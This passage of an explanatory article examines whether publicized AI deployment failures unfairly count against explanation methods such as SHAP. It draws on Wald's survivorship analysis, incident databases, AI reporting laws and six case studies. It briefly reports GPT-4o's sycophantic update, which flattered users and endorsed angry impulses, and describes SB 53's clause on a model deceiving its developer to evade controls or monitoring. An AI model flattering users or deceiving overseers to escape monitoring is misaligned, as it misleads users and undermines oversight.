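# Survivorship bias in judging explanation methods by publicized deployment failures

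## What is the argument from public failures, and where could it go wrong?

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. In machine learning, it is the basis of an objection to a common argument about explanation methods, the techniques that show what a model relies on or computes. Developers can use these methods to examine a model before deploying it (pre-launch inspection), but people disagree about whether this catches serious faults. The answer matters in practice because the EU's AI Act allows opaque models but demands sufficient explanation of their decisions, and Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, expect after-the-fact explanation to become a standard tool in many fields.

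A sceptic can start from the failures that made the news, four of which happened in the Netherlands alone. An algorithm at the tax authority led to unjustified fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. A court in The Hague outlawed SyRI, a system for detecting likely welfare fraud at the neighbourhood level. The student grants agency used a model that unfairly targeted students from non-European backgrounds. Rotterdam's risk model for welfare checks was biased against migrants and single mothers. The city's Court of Audit first disclosed that model in 2021, and an investigation coordinated by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it in detail in 2023.

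From cases like these the argument runs:

1. Outsiders found most of the known faults in high-stakes algorithms, and they did it by studying outcomes, such as who got flagged or refused.
2. Explanation methods found few of those faults.
3. So explanation methods seldom catch the faults that matter.

The part about outsiders looks right as a description of what got published. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) drew 480 incidents from a public database, and internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. The problem is generalizing from known faults to all faults. When a developer finds a fault before launch, the team fixes it or shelves the model, and usually nobody tells the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and that the public databases rely on media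 reports and submissions from the public. So the published record (news, databases, papers and court files) could look just as it does now even if inspection caught a great many faults.

One sceptical argument doesn't depend on counting cases. Buszydlik and colleagues identified five types of hazard in the Rotterdam system and asked whether an explanation method would have helped with each, under the most generous assumptions about the method. Several major hazards would have remained even with a readable model, because they arose in the procedures around it. Missing cases elsewhere don't change that finding. But the study covers only one system, which drew attention because it had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often inspection succeeds across the field.

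### What the methods do

The most common kind of explanation method gives each input a feature importance score. LIME does this for one decision at a time by varying the inputs slightly, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, a related method, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a loan model gives a 50% chance of approval with no information about an applicant, 60% given only the income, 30% given only a missed payment, and 35% given both. The missed payment lowers the chance by 20 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −22.5. The same calculation gives income +7.5, and the two values add up to the full drop of 15 points.

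When a model has many features, trying every combination is infeasible, so SHAP approximates. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) point out that one approximation treats the features as independent, and that scores can mislead when features are strongly correlated. They also describe plots of how the output changes as one input varies, and counterfactuals, which identify the smallest change that would have flipped a decision. For example, the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had had a permanent job.

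Heatmaps do a similar job for images, colouring the pixels that most influenced the output. Another approach is to build a readable model from the start, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression, though a tree with thousands of rules is not readable in practice. Concept-based methods use ideas that people already have. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, must first estimate human-defined concepts, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid in the lung, and then base its prediction on them.

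The last kind reads a neural network's internal activity. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, credits the researcher Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand networks this way. Anthropic has since analysed internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, cites this as a use with demonstrated value.

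Access to the model matters a lot for the argument, because reading internal activity requires the model itself and outsiders seldom have it. Of the dozens of cities that the Lighthouse journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. An auditor without such access may have to rely on methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, and *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?* says those methods have severe limitations. So outsiders find faults by studying outcomes, and they would do so even if explanation methods worked very well for developers.

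### One loan model, two faults

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default. Belle and Papantonis follow a fictional data scientist through a similar project. An inspector computes Shapley values and sees that the most influential input by far is the number of calls from the collections department. Staff make those calls only after a borrower has fallen behind, so the model has learned from information that won't exist when someone applies for a loan. The team deletes the column and retrains the model, leaving a line in a code repository as a record. This is a catch, meaning a real fault that inspection found before launch and the developer then fixed.

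The model has another fault: it gives some weight to how many months an applicant has spent at their current address. The inspector sees this input ranked sixth and assumes it is a sensible lending criterion. But a short stay is a poor guide to whether recent immigrants will repay, so the model rejects many who would have. The fault escapes detection, and the bank launches the model. Eighteen months later, a consumer group collects 3,000 decisions and finds that the bank refuses recent immigrants with clean repayment records twice as often as other people with the same records. A newspaper runs the story. The group's study is an outcome audit, which compares a system's outputs or effects with the truth or across groups without looking inside the model.

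A newspaper reader counts one fault, which an explanation method missed and an outcome audit found. The bank's staff would count two faults, one of which the method caught. That catch may have added little, since an ordinary accuracy test on fresh applications might also have exposed the collections column. The catches that justify inspection are marginal ones, meaning those the other checks would have missed.

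### What Wald calculated

The newspaper reader's problem is an example of selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a sample depends on something related to the question, so that patterns in the sample differ from patterns in the population. Survivorship bias is the kind of selection bias in which a filter removes some cases and the analyst sees only the rest. For example, a study of only the mutual funds still open will tend to overstate returns, because many that performed badly have closed.

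The usual illustration of survivorship bias is the wartime work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In the popular version, officers notice that returning bombers have most of their holes in the fuselage and want to put armour there. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit in the engines are the ones that didn't come back. The mathematician Casselman reviewed the sources in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, did recall that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed hits fell evenly over the aircraft. The exchange with the officers has no such support.

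The calculation is more useful than the legend. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint of eight memoranda from 1943, started from the total number of planes in combat and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. The number of losses follows by subtraction. Write a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on for the shares of all planes that return with that many hits, and q for the chance that a plane survives any one hit. A plane with two hits returns only if it survives both, so the share that took two hits in the first place must be a₂/q². Adding up every plane that took at least one hit gives

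a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

in which q is the only unknown. In one of Wald's hypothetical examples 400 planes fly and 359 return: 240 without a scratch, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The solution is q = 0.85, so each hit has a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

Wald then asked which parts were most vulnerable. In the same example, the engines make up 27% of the exposed area but have 19% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits. Dividing each part's share of hits by its share of area and multiplying by 0.85 gives the chance that a plane survives a hit there. A hit to an engine downs a plane 39% of the time, and a hit to the fuselage 5%. Wald wrote that the conclusions from a later table of this kind "can be used as guides for locating protective armor", which is about as close as the memoranda come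 to the famous advice.

This second calculation requires knowing how hits are spread across the plane, which can't be determined from the returning planes alone. If all their holes are in one area, enemy fire may never reach the rest of the plane, or every hit there may be fatal. Wald therefore took the spread of hits from the dispersion of the guns, the area of each part, or a trial with dummy bullets.

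### How far the comparison carries

The published record of software faults consists largely of survivors, the faults that got past inspection. The kinds of fault that inspection is good at finding will therefore be scarce there, as engine hits were scarce on Wald's returning planes. In both cases, the scarcity has more than one possible explanation. If faults like the collections column rarely appear in newspapers, inspection may be removing them, or developers may rarely make them.

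The comparison fails because Wald's method requires a known total. Wald knew that 41 of the 400 planes were missing, but there is no list of all the faults that existed before deployment, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them developers caught. The detection share is catches divided by catches plus escaped faults, so the unknown number of catches appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

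Wald also had hit counts for all the planes that came back, whereas many of the faults that inspection misses may do damage without anyone noticing. Counting those faults would lower the estimated share that inspection catches, just as counting unrecorded catches would raise it. So survivorship bias weakens the sceptic's inference but doesn't show that inspection works.

A subtler difference is what counts as a loss. Casselman explains that Wald assumed enemy fire had downed every missing plane, which was reasonable in a war. The equivalent assumption for software, that every abandoned model had a fault an inspector found, would be wrong because companies also abandon models over cost, weak accuracy or a change of plan. A count of shelved projects would therefore overstate how many faults inspectors caught.

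Planted-fault tests are a little like the dummy bullets. Researchers put a known fault into a model and measure how often inspectors find it. This gives the chance of catching each kind of fault, but not how common each kind is in real models.

### Finding, using and acting

The argument from public failures also conflates three questions: whether a method can find a fault, whether developers use the method, and whether anyone acts on what it finds. A fault is caught only if the answer to all three is yes.

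There are specific reasons for doubt on the first point. *In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022) reports research showing that explanation methods can be less accurate for disadvantaged subgroups, and the invented loan model's second fault concerned such a group.

Evidence on use is patchier. In the forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël calls Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique, pretty and reports never having seen anybody use it in industry. Charbel-Raphaël concedes in the post that remarks of this kind rest on feeling, and later judged some of its claims incorrect and became more hopeful about the field. Belle and Papantonis, who had help from teams at the bank group NatWest, describe SHAP as an industry standard. Both accounts could easily be true, since a bank's credit team and an image-recognition team use different tools. Orgad and colleagues write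 that methods that read a model's internal activity require specialised software and a deep understanding of the model's internals, so people without that expertise rarely adopt them.

Orgad and colleagues also separate insights from actions, which they define as decisions that people would not have made without the insight. They report a common view that interpretability research has had little effect on things like deployment decisions. An inspector may well flag the address variable in the loan model and be overruled by a sales manager who has a launch date to meet. The model is then deployed with the fault, and from outside this looks the same as a case where the method never found it.

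The detection share is the product of the three answers. Suppose a method would reveal eight faults in ten, developers apply it to a quarter of the faulty models, and its findings lead to a fix half the time. It then catches one fault in ten (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). A method that reveals only one fault in ten has the same detection share if every developer uses it and acts on its findings. A regulator considering compulsory inspection would want to know which case describes the industry. The rule could quadruple the catches in the first case, if the new inspections were as good as the old ones, but it would change nothing in the second because every developer already inspects.

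## Who found the faults in the published cases, and which faults never reach the record?

The sceptic's case begins with who found the known faults. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) in the sample that Mumtaz and colleagues drew. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456. The meaning of that 5% depends on how incidents got into the sample.

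### The 480 incidents

The sample comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,365 records that contributors and editors build mainly from news articles. Mumtaz and colleagues used keyword searches and manual review to select incidents from 2020 to 2026 that bear on the governance of systems already in use. This left 1,123 incidents, and excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. In two more rounds of manual review, they removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance.

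The sample covers only incidents involving systems in use, so it contains no faults that developers caught before launch and cannot be used to calculate the detection share. The 24 faults got past whatever checks the operator ran before launch, and the operator's own monitoring found them later. Mumtaz and colleagues did not code which tools the monitoring staff used, so the figure does not show how often an explanation method helped.

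Mumtaz and colleagues describe their data as a sample of publicly visible failures. They warn that the database probably underrepresents incidents that organisations detect and resolve before anyone outside hears of them, which may inflate the share of faults found by outsiders.

In their headline comparison, 87.5% of the 24 incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring after launch, against 5.3% of the 456. But the automated coding based compliance partly on the detection method, so an incident found by monitoring was likely to score well from the start. The coding also searched the news reports for keywords, which measures what journalists chose to mention. Evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before risky processing of personal data, turned up in 0.4% of incidents. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little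 reason to ask about the vendor's paperwork, and Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing documentation can reflect a gap in reporting. News stories would probably not mention a pre-launch inspection either, even if the company had done one.

Companies rarely fill in the missing details. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents from the same database and found only 48 tagged with a public response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. News reports also tend to lack the technical detail that would show what went wrong inside a system. The first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian is an exception, because regulators investigated it and published their reports. The researcher Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from those reports.

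### Campaigns against algorithms

Older cases show in more detail how outsiders work. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles, court documents and other public material to reconstruct 40 campaigns to make an organisation give up an algorithm. By the time of writing, organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of them after deployment. The paper counts an algorithm as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, even if others kept using it.

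Some campaigns began only when the public learned that an algorithm existed. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it. Critics then had to find out what the algorithm did, often without being able to run it. In Spain, the police used an algorithm to score women's risk of further violence and allocated protection based on the scores, so a non-profit organisation interviewed women who had been scored. Publicity could end a project quickly. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a four-year pilot of a child-maltreatment model two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it.

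Johnson and colleagues define abandonment to include a decision to stop developing a system because of its potential harms, so a model that a team shelved after looking at its Shapley values would qualify. But they searched from known cases, incident databases and experts' suggestions, and chose 40 cases partly because these had enough public documentation to build a timeline. An unpublicized decision inside a company leaves no such documentation, so the finding that most abandonments came after deployment may hold only for abandonments that followed a public campaign.

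Their set does include some algorithms that owners dropped before launch, and advance notice mattered in those cases. Missouri, for example, published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. Legal aid organisations and researchers then worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. The public knows about this outcome audit because outsiders carried it out.

Even after a public fight, relatively few owners explained why they abandoned an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or financial projections sometimes played a part.

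### Six filters between a fault and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The paper is about harm from AI systems, but a caught fault has to pass the same filters. The invented bank's loan model had one fault that was caught, the collections column, and one that escaped, the address variable that counted against recent immigrants.

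The first filter is that someone has to notice the harm. Each rejected immigrant sees one refusal, which looks much like any other. The consumer group's study was needed to show the pattern, and many faults of this kind will never be studied. The collections column passes this filter automatically, since it counts as a catch only because an inspector noticed it.

Someone must then attribute the harm to an AI system. A rejected applicant may instead blame a loan officer or a thin credit history. The inspector does not have this problem, because they are already examining the model.

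Recording is less one-sided, since both failures and catches leave records. The bank stores its loan decisions, and the consumer group keeps its spreadsheet. When Shapley values reveal a leaky column, the fix leaves a line in a code repository, perhaps "removed leaky column", which may not mention the Shapley values. A researcher with access to the repository could count the fix and still not know which check found the fault.

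The caught fault was more likely to get through the earlier stages, but it is less likely to be disclosed, because the record now has to reach someone who will report it. The applicants, the consumer group and the newspaper all have reasons to publicize the address variable, while the only people who know about the collections column work for the bank.

Whether an incident database records a failure depends on where the story appears. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. The OECD runs a second large database, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a media-monitoring service. A newspaper story about the bank's lending would probably reach both databases, but a paragraph in a conference paper about a deleted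 column might reach neither, although the AI Incident Database accepts academic articles.

The last filter is the database's definition of an incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database accepts near harm as well as harm. Their example is Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, where only the surroundings prevented an accident. A separate category, "issues", covers harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The OECD uses "hazards" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. An editor might stretch one of these categories to include the collections column, but the column can no longer cause harm once the team has deleted it.

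A fault has to pass every filter, so the chances of passing each one multiply. The product for the first four is the fault's publication rate, the chance that it enters the published record. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped fault has a 50% chance of passing each of these four filters, which gives it a publication rate of 1 in 16. If a caught fault always passes the first three, but developers disclose only one catch in 100, its publication rate is 1 in 100. An escaped fault would then be about six times as likely to be published as a caught one.

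The gap would be larger in a database. Nobody has measured the real rates, but if escaped faults also have an even chance of passing each of the last two filters, 1 in 64 gets in. If databases pick up half of the disclosed catches, and a fifth of those fit the definition, 1 caught fault in 1,000 gets in. A database would then contain about 16 failures for every catch, even if developers caught exactly half of all faults.

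The record also misses most escaped faults. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that about 2.4 million conversations in the United States in 2024 ended with a chatbot encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, after a user had raised the subject. They reached this number largely by extrapolating from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for that year, both suicides.

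The kind of fault also affects whether it is recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers is the most likely to be included. Their example of harm that is unlikely to be included is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern. The bank's address variable is a similar case. Feature importance scores are often used on models that score people from columns of data, so the record probably includes few failures or catches in the area where it would be most useful.

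### Why developers keep catches private

When an inspector catches a fault before deployment, it harms nobody outside the company, so nobody complains, sues or contacts a newspaper. The inspector could publish an account, but would need the employer's permission and would gain little from it. The team regards the fix, such as deleting a column from the data, as routine work.

Trade secrecy gives the employer a reason to refuse, because a useful account of the collections column would have to describe the bank's inputs and how it builds its training data, which competitors would like to know. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, says companies commonly redact supposed trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their AI models.

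Legal risk probably matters more for the serious faults. If an inspector writes in a memo that a draft model disadvantages immigrants, a plaintiff who later sues over the finished model can use it to argue that the bank knew. Company lawyers may therefore want such findings kept short, or may commission the inspection themselves so that legal privilege protects the results. The collections column carries little of this risk because it would have made the model inaccurate but not unlawful. Secrecy is likely to be greatest around bias, the subject of many of the best-known public failures.

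Banks check their models more formally than most industries do, and supervisors review the results. But in the United States, an examiner's findings are confidential supervisory information, which a bank may not publish without the regulator's permission. A bank usually owns its own validation report, but publishing it would invite questions about what the examiner thought.

### What the reporting laws require

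A legal duty to report could override these reasons. The EU and two American states have enacted such duties for AI, but nearly all of them apply only if harm has occurred.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The usual limit is 15 days, or 10 after a death, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The bank's address variable might qualify on the grounds of unlawful discrimination, but the collections column would not, because it never reached the market and led to no harm.

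The provider must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. Regulators will therefore build up detailed files on faults that escaped detection, but nothing comparable on faults that were caught in time. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for harmful patterns as one aim, but the warning comes after the first serious harm.

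It is unclear when Article 73 takes effect. The original Act set the date at 2 August 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that duties the amendments do not address keep their dates. On a literal reading, Article 73 may already apply. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before December 2027.

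The amending law also redirects some reports to the Commission's AI Office. According to the law's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the office will receive reports about most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and reports about systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

Article 55 covers a narrower group, the providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since 2 August 2025, and the amendments did not change that duty. A company that only uses such a model has no duty under Article 55.

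California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but one clause can also apply to unreleased models. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause excludes deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it, so a developer who provokes the behaviour in such a test before launch, and then trains it away, has no incident to report.

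SB 53 also requires developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the closest of the duties discussed here to a report on a system before release, but it covers the level of risk and doesn't require developers to list the faults they found and fixed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the time limit as 72 hours. The department also supervises banks, but the Act doesn't cover ordinary loan models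 because they aren't frontier models.

None of these duties makes the reports public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. The Californian statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts incident reports, the internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not learn which model was involved. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents as such.

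### What companies tell investors

Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have a separate duty to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Misleading statements can make them liable, so these filings are a fair test of what companies will admit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether that company had ever mentioned that type of risk.

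In 950 cases, half the total, the company mentioned the type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. In 845 cases, it mentioned the risk both times. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Discrimination fell in between, with more than half of incidents undisclosed. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not mentioned the risk beforehand, and it mentioned the risk afterwards in only one of those.

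Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning that the company's AI might produce biased results counts as disclosure, whatever happened in the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat their coverage figure as an upper bound.

By a stricter count, the company itself reported the incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. In another 23, it revised its risk warning to refer to the particular technology, product or harm. All of these incidents were already in public databases, whether or not the company reported them.

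If companies seldom report failures that are already public, they are unlikely to volunteer faults that nobody outside knows about. This inference is not certain, since a catch, unlike a failure, reflects well on a company, and the 1.7% should not be used to estimate how often companies disclose catches. But the investor standard gives them no reason to disclose, because a fault that a bank fixed with two days of retraining will hardly matter to its shareholders.

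The study also leaves out many relevant organisations. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the Commission. OpenAI, a private company, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study also doesn't cover public bodies such as Rotterdam's welfare department, which have no shareholders to inform.

### How some catches get out

Some faults become public through leaks. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool became known because insiders talked to a reporter. But newspapers have to want the story, and a tool that marked down women makes a far better one than a loan model with a column that gives away the outcome it is meant to predict. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report safety risks, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.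 Even under SB 53, the protected reports go to officials or managers, so they may never reach the published record.

Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, and some of those end up in public files. But someone has to sue first, usually over harm that has already happened, so the documents will mostly concern models that failed. They may show that an inspector raised a fault and a manager ignored it. Public records requests can reveal similar information about government systems. Students at Carnegie Mellon University used one to show that Pittsburgh had introduced predictive policing without meaningful consultation with the communities it affected. Some requests in the campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied produced only partial information.

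Research papers have the opposite slant. A team that invents an explanation method wants to show that it works, and a real fault found with it makes a good example. The team has little reason to write up the ten models in which it found nothing, or the one in which it missed a fault. Routine catches with a familiar tool are not new enough to publish. Papers can therefore show that a method can catch faults, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

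Companies also publish some findings voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its account of reading Claude's internal activity during a safety audit. Such accounts can be more detailed than anything in an incident database because the people who did the inspection wrote them. But the company chooses which faults to describe, and readers cannot tell how many others it found.

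## Had the models that failed in public been inspected before launch?

A public failure counts against an explanation method only if someone used the method on the model and missed the fault. Incident databases are little help in establishing this. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, lists the basic facts stored with each report: title, source, author, submitter, two dates and an incident number. None of these covers what the developer examined before launch, so researchers have to look into each failure separately.

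A failure can belong to one of four groups:

- Never inspected: nobody examined the model with an explanation method before launch.
- Inspected and missed: someone did, and did not find the fault.
- Known and launched: someone found the fault or gave a warning, and the organisation launched anyway.
- Unknown: public sources don't show which of these happened.

The sorting matters because a good method and a bad one can result in the same number of failures. In the earlier example, each method kept one faulty model in ten from launching, so out of 100 models with one fault each, 90 launched with the fault. The method that reveals one fault in ten missed all 90 of these faults, while the method that reveals eight in ten missed only 5. Of the other 85 models, 75 launched without inspection and 10 launched despite what the inspector found.

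### Six public failures

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients who received the same score from one such algorithm. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and their article doesn't describe what the manufacturer examined before release. The manufacturer then reproduced the result on its own data for 3.7 million patients, but this doesn't show whether it had made the comparison earlier.

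Epic Systems, a health-records software company, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems. Hospitals could therefore have inspected the model, but Epic's reply doesn't show that any did so before turning on the alerts.

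COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, began using it in May 2008. In *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, Florida State University researchers later checked the scores of people assessed in 2009. Northpointe's own 2009 study compared accuracy for black and white defendants, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Both studies compared scores with outcomes, and neither establishes what anyone examined before the county began using COMPAS.

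Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, an automated system for processing claims, in 2013. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in about two years, and the state found 93% of those it reviewed to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 out of 22,427. Records obtained under Michigan's freedom of information law suggest that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped running the system unsupervised in August 2015, according to the magazine Government Technology. That doesn't show they had a warning before launch, and the state refused to say how or why MiDAS had failed.

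In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut the hours of home care that some people received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Johnson and colleagues recount that nobody in the state could tell one of these people why their hours were cut. Officials who can't explain a decision have probably not studied the algorithm closely, but whoever built it may have.

Of the six organisations, only OpenAI has published a detailed account of its checks. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks before launch: automated tests, conversations with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. None of these was an explanation method. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt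 slightly off, but the trial users liked it, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

| System | What is known of checks before launch | Group | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | Not described | Unknown | Target: cost stood in for health |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Developer's own accuracy tests; formula open to hospital administrators | Unknown, but closest to inspected and missed | Inputs and target |
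| COMPAS in Broward County | Not described; outcome checks followed the launch | Unknown | Unequal error rates, though critics dispute that this is a fault |
| MiDAS | Not described | Unknown | Not disclosed |
| RUGS in Arkansas | Not described | Unknown | Cuts in care that officials could not explain |
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, expert testers, safety evaluations, user trial | Known and launched; no explanation method listed | Training signals |

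None of the six failures clearly involved a fault that someone inspected for and missed. Only such misses count directly against a method's ability to find faults, so these cases give the sceptic very little support on that point. They give the methods' defenders no more, since outsiders don't know what happened in five of the six. Those five can't be classed as "never inspected" just because the coverage mentions no inspection. Reporters seldom ask about it, as the 480-incident study showed for compliance paperwork.

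The GPT-4o update is a case with a known warning before launch, but the warning came from people talking to the model. The case therefore shows how OpenAI weighed vague unease against good metrics, not how well explanation methods work. If a tester had found the problem with a tool that reads internal activity and OpenAI had launched anyway, the launch would not have been a failure of the method. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation, so OpenAI is not the only company where insiders raised a problem without effect.

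### When the target is wrong

Even a careful inspection would probably have missed the fault in the care-management algorithm. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to predict the patient's costs the following year. It doesn't use race. An inspector computing Shapley values would presumably have found earlier costs and serious diagnoses among the most important inputs, as they should be in a good predictor of cost.

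The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust keep people away from doctors. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

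An explanation method shows how a model arrives at its prediction, but the mistake here was in what the developer had asked the model to predict. Anyone could have learned the target from the documentation, without any special technique. A clinician who saw a heavy weight on past spending might have wondered about people who can't get to a doctor, but the weight alone wouldn't show that race was involved or how large the effect was. Someone had to compare the scores with health records to find that out.

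Knowing the target helped once the comparison had turned up a problem. Obermeyer and colleagues could work out the cause because they could see the algorithm's objective as well as its inputs and outputs, which outsiders seldom can. They then trained their own models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. When the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

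Outcome tests can also miss a wrong target if the tester uses the same target. The care-management algorithm would have passed any check of predicted against actual cost, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. Similarly, OpenAI's update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial before launch also relied on what users liked. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy.

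Feature importance scores for single answers seem unlikely to have revealed the change in GPT-4o, since each flattering reply could look like ordinary politeness. A tool that reads the model's internal activity might have detected a general shift towards agreement, if someone had thought to look for one. OpenAI's account gives no evidence about whether either method would have worked.

### When the fault is a difference in error rates

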